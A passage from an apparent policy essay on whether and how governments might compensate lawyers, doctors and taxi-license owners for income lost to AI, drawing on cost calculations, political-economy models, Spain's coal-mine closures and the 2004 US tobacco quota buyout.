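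Kleiner and Soltas also estimated that the higher wages make up for only about 60% of what the required training costs workers. If that holds for lawyers, the average new lawyer gets no windfall from the license even though it raises her pay. Tullock made the same point about degrees, but the result here is even worse for the entrant. The premium would then be a poor measure of what a lawyer has gained from licensing over her career, though it does measure what she would lose from now on.

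Even with a reliable estimate of the licensing premium, a government would have to separate that premium from the value of skill. Suppose a lawyer earns $150,000 and would earn $135,000 if anyone could practice law. AI then cuts her income to $90,000. At most $15,000 of the $60,000 she loses is license rent, and the rest, at least $45,000, is a fall in the value of her skill.

### What it would cost to pay every lawyer

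Suppose the license accounts for 10% of a lawyer's $150,000 income and she has 20 years left to work. She would lose $15,000 a year if AI wiped out the premium. The value today of a yearly loss R over n years, at a rate of return r, is

V = R × (1 − (1 + r)^−n) / r

At 5%, this comes to about $187,000. The United States has about 1.3 million lawyers, so paying each that amount would cost about $243 billion. That is nearly 180 times the central estimate for buying every New York taxi medallion.

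The result changes a great deal with the premium and the years left.

| License premium, as a share of income | 10 years left | 20 years left | 30 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $58,000 | $93,000 | $115,000 |
| 10% | $116,000 | $187,000 | $231,000 |
| 15% | $174,000 | $280,000 | $346,000 |

The total loss would be about $75 billion if the top left cell applied to every lawyer, and about $450 billion if the bottom right cell did. Auctions or past sales could narrow such a range for fishing permits or taxi plates, but law licenses have neither. The figures also assume that AI removes the whole premium at once, and the losses would be half as large if it removed half.

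Instead of paying a lump sum, the government could pay the $15,000 each year, which would cost $19.5 billion in the first year. Unlike the proctors' annuities, these payments could stop if AI did less harm than expected.

### Debt relief, age and wage insurance

A government could avoid estimating the premium by paying for something it can observe, such as student debt or a fall in income. The table compares three lawyers who each earned $150,000 before AI and expect to retire at 65. The first is 35, owes $120,000 in student loans, and now earns $110,000. The second is 60, has no debt, and also now earns $110,000. The third is 45, has no debt, and now earns $170,000 because she supervises AI. Under the wage insurance in the table, the government pays half of any fall in income for five years.

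| Payment | Age 35, income down | Age 60, income down | Age 45, income up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% premium until retirement | $231,000 | $65,000 | $187,000 |
| Student debt relief | $120,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Wage insurance, value today | $87,000 | $87,000 | $0 |

Debt relief is easy to administer because lenders know what each person owes. It fits the reliance argument, since the state required the training that the loan paid for. But like paying off taxi owners' loans, it favors people who borrowed. The state would also have to limit it to loans taken out before a fixed date so that students don't borrow more.

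Basing payments on the years left until retirement favors the youngest lawyers, as the annuities favored young proctors. But if the 35-year-old finds equally well-paid work after five years, she loses only five years of the premium, worth about $65,000, the same as the 60-year-old who retires. The state could instead pay older lawyers a larger share of their calculated loss because they are less likely to find new work, although some of them would have retired soon anyway.

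Of the three, only wage insurance depends on what has happened to a person's income. It pays nothing to lawyers who have gained from AI, and it covers the people Nunes described, who keep their jobs but lose pay. It would also be much cheaper than paying everyone. If 130,000 lawyers, a tenth of the total, each lost $40,000 a year, replacing half of that loss would cost $2.6 billion a year.

The weakness of wage insurance is that income can fall for many reasons, such as a lawyer choosing to work fewer hours or losing a large client to another firm. Paying only half of the loss leaves people with some reason to keep earning. But wage insurance covers the lost value of skills as well as lost license rent, so it is hard to explain why only lawyers should have it.

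### Admitting fewer new lawyers and doctors

A profession could also protect its members by admitting fewer new ones, which would cost the state little. Suppose that each year 3% of lawyers retire and the state admits only enough new ones to replace two thirds of them. The profession would shrink by 1% a year, or about 10% in ten years. AI could take over lawyers' work much faster. Fees would also rise with fewer lawyers, and more clients would switch to chatbots.

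Training fewer doctors because of AI would make it harder for some patients to see a doctor. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) lists provider shortages among the problems the state's pilot is meant to address. Training fewer doctors would also be risky while the pilot's AI has completed fewer than 600 renewals.

It would also hurt people who have lost other jobs and want to enter a licensed one. R Street cites research finding that looser licensing can offset more than 90% of the harm automation does to workers' chances of moving up the income ladder. That research concerned robots, not chatbots, but a translator who loses her work to AI and wants to become a nurse already faces years of training.

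Honest information about the job market may achieve much of what a new limit on entry would. If lawyers' incomes fall, fewer students will apply to law school, provided they don't expect the state to make up the lost income.

### Human sign-off, paid for by customers

Requiring a licensed person to approve whatever the AI produces lets license holders keep earning money. The requirement is partly a safety measure and partly compensation, and customers pay for both.

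Suppose an AI can write a will for $20, but the law requires a lawyer to approve it, which costs another $100. If the lawyer's check catches errors worth $40 to the client on average, the rule leaves the client $60 worse off. Only $30 of that goes to the lawyer, because she could have earned $70 in the same time doing other work. The other $30 is wasted, because she spends $70 worth of time on a check worth $40. A transition levy of $30 on each AI-written will, paid to lawyers, would give them the same gain at half the cost to clients.

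If the check were worth $150 to the client, the rule would make sense even if nobody wanted to help lawyers. Medical checks may often be worth that much. Some medicines that Doctronic renews require blood tests for safe use, and Nonalgorithmic cites researchers who found no public evidence that the AI can see a patient's test results. Patients can also hold a doctor who signs responsible, because the doctor has a licensing board and a malpractice insurer. Doctronic has malpractice insurance too, but its terms of service limit damages and require arbitration.

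The acne pilot offers a way to separate safety from compensation. The company can move to lighter review only with the state's written approval, after its AI has reached 95% agreement with physicians and caused no serious harm. Under such a rule, doctors' fees for checking fall as the AI is shown to be reliable. If a profession wants every case reviewed even after errors have become rare, the review requirement is mostly compensation, and the state should give it an end date, as it would a levy.

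Requiring sign-off is also a poor way to compensate people who have lost income. The money goes to whoever signs, which could be a few lawyers at a company like Superlegal, and lawyers who can't find such work get nothing. If the rule were permanent, future lawyers would collect the fees too, and students would train for the profession to get them.

### Paying people whether or not they hold a license

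Congress has mostly looked at help for workers in general. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a House bill that would tax large AI companies on either their revenue or the value of the tokens (small units of data) their models process, whichever raises more. The rates would start at 2% for tokens and 3% for revenue, and would rise if unemployment went above 5%. The money would create jobs in areas such as construction and elder care.

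Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give Americans shares in those companies. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of AI models, which the government would redistribute in some way. None of the proposals that Osmonbekov describes would buy out professional licenses or compensate holders for losing the income that comes with them.

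The House bill would do little for lawyers whose incomes fell while they kept working, because the tax rate depends on unemployment. Even if 130,000 lawyers lost their jobs, the national unemployment rate would rise by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The bill would also offer them new work, but it might pay far less than their old work.

A payment to everyone avoids most of the problems in this section. The government wouldn't have to prove that AI caused a loss, separate license rent from skill, or explain why a lawyer deserves money and a translator doesn't. A 2024 California bill, which missed its deadlines in the legislature, would have tested payments of $1,000 a month for people who were unemployed because of automation or AI. But officials would have had to work out which layoffs AI had caused. New York asks employers to disclose whether AI was a reason when they announce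 mass layoffs, but by October 2025 none had said it was.

The drawback is that each person would get little. The $19.5 billion a year that would replace a 10% premium for every lawyer comes to about $115 for each of the roughly 170 million people in the US labor force. Raising that $19.5 billion with a 3% tax would take $650 billion of taxable AI revenue a year.

A state that wanted to recognize the training it had required could add debt relief to a general payment. Giving 200,000 recent law graduates $50,000 each would cost $10 billion, about 4% of the cost of paying every lawyer for the lost premium.

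## Whether payment reduces resistance

Paying people to accept a reform that would hurt them is an old idea. *On Paying Workers to Stop Working* (Pelc 2025) traces it to Matthew Decker, who proposed in 1743 that people who lost their jobs to freer trade should keep their salaries, for life if necessary. But governments often fail to make such deals even when the winners could afford to pay, and people who would not lose from a reform also resist it.

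### Voting without knowing who will lose

Fernandez and Rodrik's *Resistance to Reform* (1991) uses a simple example to show that a majority can reject a reform that would leave a majority better off. The version below uses 100 voters and dollar amounts.

| Voters | Number | Effect on each |
|---|---|---|
| Already in the growing trade | 40 | Gains $2,000 |
| In the shrinking trade, will move successfully | 20 | Gains $2,000 |
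| In the shrinking trade, will not | 40 | Loses $2,000 |

The reform brings a net gain of $40,000. If everyone knew whether they would gain or lose, it would pass by 60 votes to 40. But suppose the 60 people in the shrinking trade know only that 20 of them will gain. Each has a one-third chance of gaining $2,000 and a two-thirds chance of losing $2,000, an expected loss of $667. All 60 vote against the reform and it fails, even though none of them is irrational or especially afraid of risk.

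The winners could promise to repay the 40 losers in full. That would cost $80,000, or $1,333 from each of the 60 winners, who would each keep $667. But as Fernandez and Rodrik themselves point out, those 60 are a majority and can vote to cancel the payments once the reform has passed.

Paying when the reform passes avoids the problem and costs less. Giving each of the 60 uncertain voters $700 in cash costs $42,000, which the 40 certain winners can cover by paying $1,050 each. Everyone then expects to gain. But the 40 uncertain voters who turn out to lose still end up $1,300 worse off, so a payment large enough to win a vote can be much too small to make up for the loss.

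Uncertainty can also help a bad reform pass, but voters can repeal it once they see the results. If they reject a good reform, they never see its results and have no reason to change their minds. Fernandez and Rodrik therefore expect existing rules to survive too often. In South Korea, Taiwan, Chile and Turkey, authoritarian governments opened up trade against the wishes of businesses, which later became the policy's strongest defenders. *Resistance to Reform* (2004), a published comment on their article, adds that reform encourages people to move into the trades that benefit, and that these people then vote to keep it.

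This theory fits lawyers better than taxi owners. A lawyer can't easily tell whether she will be among the few who earn more by supervising AI or the many who lose clients. The owner of a taxi license has little doubt that robotaxis will lower its price, unless they have to operate under existing licenses.

### Losing political power

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*, doubt that lost income is the main reason powerful groups block new technology. They argue that a group strong enough to block a technology should also be able to let it in and tax the profits, while a group without power can't block it. So they expect resistance from groups that have power and would lose it because of the change.

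Their model has a monopolist that also runs the government. It blocks a better rival if

qT + Π − K > s(T + G)

Here T is what it collects from citizens while in power, Π is its profit from the old technology, K is the cost of blocking the rival, and G is what it could collect by taxing the rival. It stays in power with probability q if it blocks the rival and s if it doesn't.

Suppose T is $100 million, Π is $50 million, K is $10 million and G is $80 million. If the monopolist has a 90% chance of staying in power whether or not it blocks the rival, blocking is worth $130 million and letting the rival in is worth $162 million, so it lets the rival in. If letting the rival in cuts that chance to 40%, doing so is worth only $72 million, so the monopolist blocks.

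Acemoglu and Robinson use the model to explain why landowners in Britain and Germany tolerated industry while those in Russia and Austria-Hungary resisted it. In 1850 Britain had 9,797 kilometers of railway and Russia had 501. Landowners stood to lose income in all four countries, but those in Britain and Germany expected to keep their political influence. Acemoglu and Robinson call this explanation speculative, and a comparison of four countries can't rule out others.

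The argument still bears on what a payment can achieve, even though license holders don't run governments. A trade association that accepts a buyout loses its members and with them its influence over later decisions. British family doctors were already due compensation in 1948, but they still held out for control over their work.

### Promises that governments may not keep

Governments can also fail by helping people stay in a declining trade. Dixit and Londregan (1995), in *Redistributive Politics and Economic Efficiency*, argue that losers from technical change often get subsidies or protection when it would be more efficient to help them move to other work. People will move only if they expect no extra help for staying. But politicians hand out money to win votes, and the people who stay may be the ones whose votes they want.

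A driver who could earn $50,000 in another job but only $40,000 by driving should switch. But if she expects the state to give struggling drivers $10,000 a year, she has no financial reason to leave, and once enough drivers have stayed, the state comes under pressure to pay. A trade whose influence depends on its size may even prefer this kind of help to a buyout.

The history of Trade Adjustment Assistance, a US program of income support and retraining for people who lost jobs to imports, shows why workers distrust promises of future help. Kapstein describes in *Trade Liberalization and the Politics of Trade Adjustment Assistance* how workers' early enthusiasm turned to skepticism, and says the program never fully covered their losses. Congress let the program lapse for new applicants in July 2022, although imports continued.

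### Votes in Spanish coal towns

The best evidence that payment can win political support comes from Spain. In October 2018 the Socialist government agreed with unions and mining companies to close 28 coal mines by the end of 2019. About 1,677 miners and subcontractors would lose their jobs. Miners over 48, or with 25 years' service, could retire early. Younger miners got retraining and €10,000, plus 35 days' pay for each year worked. The government committed €250 million in support and investment for the mining areas, or about €149,000 for each lost job.

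Bolet, Green and González-Eguino (2023), in *How to Get Coal Country to Vote for Climate Policy*, compared 108 mining municipalities with 416 others in the same three provinces across five general elections from 2008 to 2019. The two groups had followed similar trends before the agreement. In April 2019 the Socialist share of the vote rose by 1.8 percentage points more in the mining municipalities than in the others.

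That is a small gain, but a party that closes a town's main industry would normally expect to lose votes. Bolet and colleagues cite a study in which Spanish governing parties lost 1.6 points in municipalities where a company moved jobs abroad. If the mine closures would have done similar damage without the agreement, the agreement's true effect was closer to 3.4 points. Nobody can check this, because no mining town in Bolet and colleagues' own study had its mine closed without help.

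The gain was no larger in towns with a higher share of miners, so payments to individual miners probably don't explain it. It was about 1.8 points larger in Asturias, where mining is more heavily unionized, than in the other two provinces. Unions there and elsewhere held local meetings to explain the deal. This is only weak evidence that unions contributed to the gain, since Asturias differs from the other provinces in more than unionization, but interviews with people involved in the talks supported the idea.

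Spain's coal industry also could not easily refuse. It depended on subsidies that EU rules were about to end, so the unions were bargaining mainly over how the mines would close. Taxi owners who think they can keep robotaxis out have less reason to settle. Part of the Spanish money went to redeveloping whole towns. Taxi drivers live all over a city, so a government can't win them over by investing in one place.

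### Trade layoffs and calls for protection

American trade policy provides evidence from many more places. *Costly Jobs* (2011), by the political scientist Yotam Margalit, uses plant-level records of jobs lost to foreign competition to study presidential elections. Bolet and colleagues report his estimate that each additional percentage point of trade-related layoffs in a county lowered the vote share of the president's party by 0.15 points. Between 2000 and 2004, this loss was smaller where the government had approved more of the affected workers for trade assistance.

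The comparison is observational, and places where more workers got help may also have had stronger unions or better-run employment offices, either of which could have softened the reaction. It also measures anger at the president, which can fall without anyone becoming more favorable to trade.

Kim and Pelc studied resistance more directly in *The Politics of Trade Adjustment Versus Trade Protection*, by mapping demands for protection from imports. They found fewer demands in counties with a history of successful applications for trade assistance, after allowing for how hard imports had hit each county. The result held within the steel industry, which often asks for protection. Successful applications also helped Democratic candidates.

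The Cato Institute's *Walking Trade Adjusted Eggshells* called the finding surprising because it judged that the program had failed to win support for trade. Both the finding and that judgment could be right, since a county whose workers get help may ask for fewer tariffs even if its voters still dislike trade. Fewer demands to keep robotaxis out might be enough for a government that wants to admit them.

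### Survey experiments on AI and automation

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a made-up political statement about automation and AI that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced. Among the rest, who read no statement, 64% wanted the government to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

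Almost 43% of participants said they would sign a real online petition, but only about 3% did. Of those who signed, 52% chose a petition based on the balanced statement, which promised both to promote AI and to protect workers, while 12% chose the optimistic petition. The few who signed therefore mostly wanted AI and protection together, but nobody offered them a specific payment or asked what they would give up for it.

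Lower prices may matter more to the general public than compensation. Magistro, Loewen and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss*, asked about 8,000 people in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States to judge a company that automates, varying what each person read about jobs, wages and prices. People were much more likely to call the decision fair if prices fell by 20% to 50%, and responded less to changes in jobs or wages. A transition levy uses up some of the price cut, so even if it wins over license holders, it could make the technology less popular with customers.

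None of the information changed which policies people supported, and retraining was the most popular throughout. This is a problem for governments because the retraining they provide may not help much. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) found that the main US job-training program had largely failed to make workers more resilient to automation. Few participants got formal retraining, so the finding applies to that program rather than to retraining in general. Apprenticeships and partnerships with private employers worked best.

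People can also want compensation without opposing AI. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) gave some of 1,041 working-age British adults direct experience of generative AI. The experience did not make them feel more at risk, but it made them more positive about the technology and more supportive of progressive social policy. A poll by Blue Rose Research (2026) found that 79% of American voters worried that the government had no plan to protect workers from AI job losses. Some of those voters may welcome AI but want a plan.

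These experiments measured opinions right after people read a text or used a tool. None paid license holders and then checked whether they stopped opposing a competitor.

### The tobacco quota buyout

The US tobacco quota is a closer match to taxi licenses. Starting in the 1930s, it limited how much leaf farmers could sell. By 2004 there were roughly 400,000 quota owners, many of whom rented their quota to farmers instead of growing tobacco themselves. That October, Congress replaced the system with an open market at a cost of about $10 billion.

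Owners received $7 for each pound of quota they had held in 2002, and active growers received $3, with both payments spread over ten years. An owner who rented out 10,000 pounds got $70,000, and the tenant got $30,000. At a 5% return, the owner's ten yearly payments of $7,000 were worth about $54,000 at the start.

The groups that had defended quotas for decades now had different reasons to give them up. Cigarette makers were buying more foreign leaf, and the government had cut quotas by about half since 1997, so owners could see their holdings shrinking. Growers wanted to stop paying rent on quotas, and manufacturers wanted cheaper leaf. Health groups supported a buyout if the Food and Drug Administration also gained power over cigarettes. The Senate passed a bill that combined the two, but the final law included only the buyout.

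Tobacco manufacturers and importers financed the buyout through a charge based on their market shares. The charge on cigarettes was about five cents a pack, which smokers probably paid in the end. The companies recovered some of the cost because leaf prices fell by around a fifth, and the buyout also replaced payments they had promised growers after the lawsuits of the 1990s.

Tobacco production fell by about a quarter in 2005 and recovered much of the loss over the next few years, but the number of farms did not recover. The Department of Agriculture's farm census counted 56,977 tobacco farms in 2002 and 16,234 in 2007, while the average tobacco area per farm roughly tripled. Many small growers took the payment and stopped growing tobacco, and larger ones expanded without having to rent quota.

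The tobacco quotas never came back after the 2004 buyout, so the payment worked in that respect. It did not make tobacco states friendlier to health regulation. When Congress gave the FDA power over tobacco in 2009, both of North Carolina's senators, a Republican and a Democrat, voted against it. Their votes may have had as much to do with cigarette factories as with farmers. But health groups had lost their best leverage in 2004, because growers no longer needed their help to get a buyout. A government that wants two concessions should get both in the law that provides the money.

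### Does payment teach groups to resist?

The main objection to buying consent is that other groups learn to withhold theirs. Withholding consent can be worthwhile even if the chance of success is small. Suppose each license holder pays $2,000 toward a campaign that raises the chance of a $133,333 payment by two percentage points. The campaign is worth $2,667 on average to each of them, whether or not they mind the reform.

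Taxi owners in Sydney gained another A$50,000 a plate by refusing an offer, and Queensland fishers who had taken assistance asked for three more years of it. These cases show that a group will ask for more when it can, but not that paying one trade led another to resist, which is the more serious claim and much harder to test. Kim and Pelc found that counties that had received help asked for less protection, which suggests that help doesn't encourage people to make demands. Their evidence concerns help for laid-off workers, though, and a large payment to owners might have a different effect.

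Whether compensation pays for further lobbying depends on what the group has left to defend. A taxi owner who receives $133,333 could give some of it to a campaign, but if the state has canceled her license, she would gain little from keeping robotaxis out. If she keeps the license and collects lease payments from robotaxi companies, she has the money and a reason to oppose any additional permits.

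American peanut farmers also had quotas, which Congress bought out in 2002. Unlike tobacco growers, they then became eligible for the main federal crop subsidies, and they have continued to lobby over the level of support. The contrast with tobacco suggests that the design of a buyout affects later lobbying, but tobacco also has political enemies that peanuts don't, which may be part of the reason.

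Waiting may also make a payment easier to agree on. Pelc found that people in jobs threatened by automation or offshoring identified less with their work and were more willing to give it up in exchange for government money. If taxi drivers react the same way, their resistance will fall as robotaxis spread. But by then passengers will have waited longer for the benefits, and license prices may have collapsed.

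### Owners and people who hold no license

An owner who rents out a license loses money if it becomes worthless, so money can replace the whole loss. A driver also loses a job. Pelc asked employed Americans in 2022 how willing they would be to stop working for a monthly check equal to their full salary. When he didn't say who would pay, 69% leaned toward accepting and a quarter leaned toward refusing. People were less willing to accept a check from the government than one from their former employer. They were more willing to halve their hours than to stop completely, even though the pay was the same.

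The question was hypothetical, and people might respond differently to a real offer. Dutch dairy farmers were offered more than their farms were worth if they sold, as part of an effort to cut nitrogen pollution. The offer met nationwide protests, although 40% of the farmers had said in an earlier poll that they would give up farming for the right price. The protesters and the 40% may have been different people. A voluntary scheme can succeed if enough owners sell, even if the rest still protest.

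Paying license owners may leave much of the opposition in place. In South Korea, most taxi companies surveyed in 2026 viewed robotaxis favorably, while most drivers opposed them. In New York, a payment to medallion owners would leave out most app drivers and transit workers. In the tobacco buyout, tenants who grew the crop on someone else's quota received $3 of every $10 paid, but hired farmworkers got nothing and had little say in the deal.

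Spain won over employees by negotiating with their unions and offering pensions and severance pay, which was affordable for 1,677 people. Giving 80,000 New York app drivers $40,000 each, perhaps a year's income, would cost $3.2 billion, more than twice the combined price of all the city's taxi medallions. Even then, only drivers who believed they could find other work when the money ran out would agree.
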